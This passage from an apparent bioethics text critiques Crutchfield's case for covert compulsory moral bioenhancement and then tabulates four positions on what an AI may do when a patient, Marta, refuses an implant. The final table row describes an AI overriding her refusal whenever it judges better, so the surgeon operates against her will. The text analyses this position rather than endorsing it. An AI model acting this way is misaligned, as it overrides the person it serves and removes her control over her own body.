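In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues only that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret. He assumes that it would be safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm, and he treats it as a matter of public health, like fluoride in drinking water. Doctors might give it to children along with their vaccinations without telling the children or their parents.

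Crutchfield argues that a secret programme would be more likely to work than an open one because fewer people would avoid it. The authorities would not need fines or prison to enforce it, and the rich could not buy their way out. He concedes that an open programme is more transparent and might do more for trust and solidarity, but he ranks those values lower. He also claims that secrecy protects autonomy, because people who knew that a drug had caused their new values would struggle to accept them as their own.

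The comparison of liberties is misleading. A burglar who drugs a householder doesn't need to threaten him, but that doesn't mean he respects the householder's freedom more. The argument about autonomy has a similar fault. Crutchfield admits that the new capacities would not really be the person's own, so secrecy would protect only the belief that they were. Alexander Zambrano objected that covert enhancement fails the usual conditions for restricting liberty for public health, and that it undermines autonomy more than an open programme would. Crutchfield rejects both points in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

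He also defends some loss of autonomy by comparing it to quarantine and to the forced treatment of people whose mental disorders make them dangerous, both of which he considers acceptable. The Committee rejects forced treatment, so the second comparison will not persuade anyone who shares its reading of Article 12.

Crutchfield acknowledges that anyone who finds secret enhancement intolerable may infer from the article's conclusion that moral enhancement should not be compulsory at all. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues outright that it should be both compulsory and covert. If someone could give Marta the effects of her implant through the tap water, secrecy would be worse for her than an open override. She would have no chance to refuse, Iris could not help her, and she would not know there was anything to complain about.

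### Four positions on Marta's refusal

Marta's refusal stands under three of the four main positions on what an AI may do. Persson and Savulescu's defence of the God Machine doesn't commit them to the fourth, because they justify overriding people by the need to protect victims, not by a claim that machines judge better.

| Position | What the AI may do | What happens to Marta | What could change this |
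|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Explain, suggest alternatives and disagree | She goes without the implant, as she wishes | Marta changes her mind |
| Support with a last-resort substitute | Support her, and give evidence to a substitute if there is one | She goes without it, because she can decide with Iris's help | An assessor finds that she can't make this decision even with support |
| Delegation | Decide within the terms she sets, while she can still withdraw its authority | She goes without it, because she has not delegated the decision | Marta authorises the AI to choose and agrees to the operation |
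| Substitution by the better judge | Decide whenever it judges better than she does | The surgeon operates against her will | The AI concludes that she would be better off without the implant |
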